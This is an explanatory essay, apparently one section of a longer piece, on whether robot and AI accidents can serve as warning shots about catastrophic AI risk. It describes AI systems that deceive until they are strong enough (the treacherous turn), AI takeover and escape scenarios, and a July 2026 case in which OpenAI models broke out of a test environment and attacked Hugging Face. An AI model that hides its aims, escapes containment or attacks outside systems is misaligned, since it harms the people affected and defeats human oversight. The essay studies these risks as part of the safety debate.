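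Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to act against people. One obvious objection is that good behaviour could never count as evidence against this, because a treacherous AI would behave well too. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection, that small accidents make advanced AI safer by weeding out bad designs. They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions.

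This kind of filter catches only visible faults. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already deceive people, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and use AI to detect lies. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues the wrong aims with disastrous results, a speculative risk because its true probability may be zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labeling risks speculative and then giving them low priority. Crash statistics can't settle the two sides' disagreement about whether detection will keep up with deception.

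### Whether a warning shot will come

In Bostrom's story nobody gets a clear warning. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) started a debate on LessWrong about whether anyone would. Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably bad). By "substantial" he meant changing the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. No robot accident has come close to changing that many minds.

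An AI about as clever as a very smart politician would qualify if it escaped, tried to take over the world and managed to take over only North Korea. Kokotajlo considered this unlikely because the range between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail is narrow. An AI in that range would probably know it and wait until it was stronger. Kokotajlo put the chance that one would try anyway, despite poor odds, and fail at about 5%.

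One commenter replied that the range is narrow only if the AI has to take over a country, and that killing many people, or just scaring them, takes much less. The commenter expected plenty of failures that would look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Developers would gradually eliminate these until only the patient, treacherous kind remained. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them. The commenter also thought that convincing half of all sceptics was too high a bar, since even COVID-19 probably hadn't changed that many minds about pandemics that could end humanity.

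*Preparing for a warning shot* also argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warning looks weaker now, partly because AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others. An AI could be skilled enough to do serious damage and still make an elementary mistake that exposes it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly tested these views, although it involved no robots. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, with some safeguards turned off, when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that observers called this the first real case of researchers losing control of an AI. The incident supports the commenter's prediction of alarming failures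 well short of a takeover, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who was asking about AI that tries to seize power.

Experts disagreed about what the break-in meant. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, who called it a warning shot, and the computer scientist John Thickstun, who noted that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. By late August, OpenAI itself was calling the break-in a warning shot (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026).

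Russell's robot does what its owners ask when it cooks the cat, but that is still a failure of aims. The same could be true of the agent in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), although the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denied that it had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

### Why there may be no agreed alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) predicted this sort of disagreement in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to seem calm while checking how others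 react, and they see only other people who seem calm.

Yudkowsky argued that AI will give warning signs like smoke but never one like a fire alarm, because experts will be able to dispute each sign until the end. Smoke is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky was writing about signs that human-level AI is near, not about accidents. A filmed accident is a little more like an alarm than those signs are, since viewers know that millions of others have seen it too, but they may still disagree about what it means. The writer Gwern has called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because some people may see a near miss where others see a minor bug.

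In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI in charge of hospital machines that kills thousands of intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. The first hospitals blame a power cut or a faulty update, lawyers suggest other causes, and by the time investigators find the real one, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. Elmore considers ChatGPT such a warning, though it had harmed nobody, because it contradicted firm expectations about what computers could do.

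People could prepare by agreeing in advance which events should lead to which responses. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Experts may find it hard to agree. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes.

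### What accidents reveal about companies

Robot accidents are better evidence about the organisations that build and run AI than about the aims of future machines. Cummings warned in 2023 that companies would cut corners to reach the market quickly unless governments and clear standards stopped them. The trainee operator in Xiangyang, Waymo's failed fix for school buses and Cruise's silence about the dragging all fit that warning. A robot's maker may also owe compensation only if the victim can prove a defect.

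These failings can occur whatever the machine is aiming at. A developer under similar pressure could rush out a model with harmful aims, test it badly and stay quiet about the first signs of trouble. People can learn from robot accidents that companies can be wrong about their own safeguards, and that lesson also applies to more capable AI. OpenAI, for example, had described the test environment from which its models escaped as "highly isolated".

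Accidents can also teach engineers things they wouldn't learn in a laboratory. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event* (Cuthbertson, 2025), Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, compares new AI incidents to plane crashes, because the causes usually become obvious only afterwards. But engineers can learn from an accident this way only if they can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, and changed the design. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developers retrain it until it misbehaves less often, without discovering what went wrong inside it.

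Some robot accidents can be traced to a specific fault. Cruise, for example, traced its robotaxi's crash into a bus to one faulty prediction. But as makers replace separate components with a single foundation model, they may find it harder to identify a cause and could learn less from each accident.

### How accidents can mislead

Accidents can also lead people to adopt remedies that do nothing about harmful aims. Barriers at robot shows and better cameras on delivery robots prevent injuries, but neither would restrain a capable AI with goals its makers didn't intend. A robot that failed to see a child would be safer with more intelligent software. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to argue for smarter AI after a much larger disaster too, on the grounds that the last one was too dumb to notice the problem. They also mention that the US responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly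 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. After a robot accident, politicians might likewise push for AI policies they already favoured.

Robot accidents may also give people the wrong idea of what AI harm looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a transport accident is fairly easy to blame on a product, and that the maker's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, researchers still dispute how much harm social media products do. If advanced AI does harm gradually or out of sight, people who expect something like a car crash may not recognise it.

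Some people make the opposite complaint. Angwin (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, argued that talk of human extinction distracts regulators from the harm that driverless cars already do. Attention is limited, but some remedies would help with both problems. Cummings wants regulators who understand AI and set limits on where it can operate, and such regulators would be useful whether the danger was a taxi or a superintelligence. (Cummings has little patience with the second worry, and calls people who say machines can already outsmart humans "Chicken Littles".)

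A warning that relies on crashes also becomes less convincing as crashes get rarer. Zipper (2026) describes how robotaxi boosters use the cars' low crash rates to suggest that regulations holding them back are effectively killing people. Anyone who had cited those crashes as a sign of AI's dangers would have to admit that the cars were safer than human drivers, and listeners might then dismiss the rest of the warning. By the end of Bostrom's story, the people who predicted disaster have been wrong about robots so often that few listen to them about general AI.

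### Whether it is honest

The 2015 commenter who wanted to promote robotics saw no harm in letting people draw a conclusion that the evidence hardly supported. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects this kind of tactic in campaigners who fear superintelligence but talk about job losses or bioterrorism instead. The same objections apply to robot accidents. Soares argues that the tactic is dishonest, and that people tend to notice when campaigners emphasize a problem that isn't their main concern. The tactic also produces rules for the wrong problem, and there may be too little time to lead people gradually from small worries to large ones. Soares thinks it is probably unnecessary too, having met elected officials who were already more worried about superintelligence than about terrorists using AI.

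Soares may be too confident that the tactic fails. People in the carry-over experiments generalised their distrust from one algorithm to another, but the extra distrust disappeared once they learned that the two had little in common. A campaigner who honestly explained how a kicking humanoid differs from a superintelligence might therefore lose much of the accident's persuasive effect.

An accident can still be part of an honest argument. Cruise's silence is evidence that companies conceal failures, so a campaigner can fairly cite it. Russell's cat is also a fair illustration, since he presents it as invented. It would be misleading to show the video from Urumqi and say that AI is out of control without mentioning that the robot was performing a martial-arts routine beside an unprotected crowd. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes how a robotaxi's mistake becomes a headline,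 then a symbol, then a warning. One way to test such a warning is to ask whether it would still persuade people who knew the cause of the accident and the whole fleet's safety record.

Citing accidents is different from hoping for them. Elmore has often heard people on the same side of the debate say they just have to hope for warning shots. Elmore calls this callous because the point of the work is to prevent disasters. One reader suggested hoping instead for moments when the public happens to be paying attention, which don't require anyone to get hurt.
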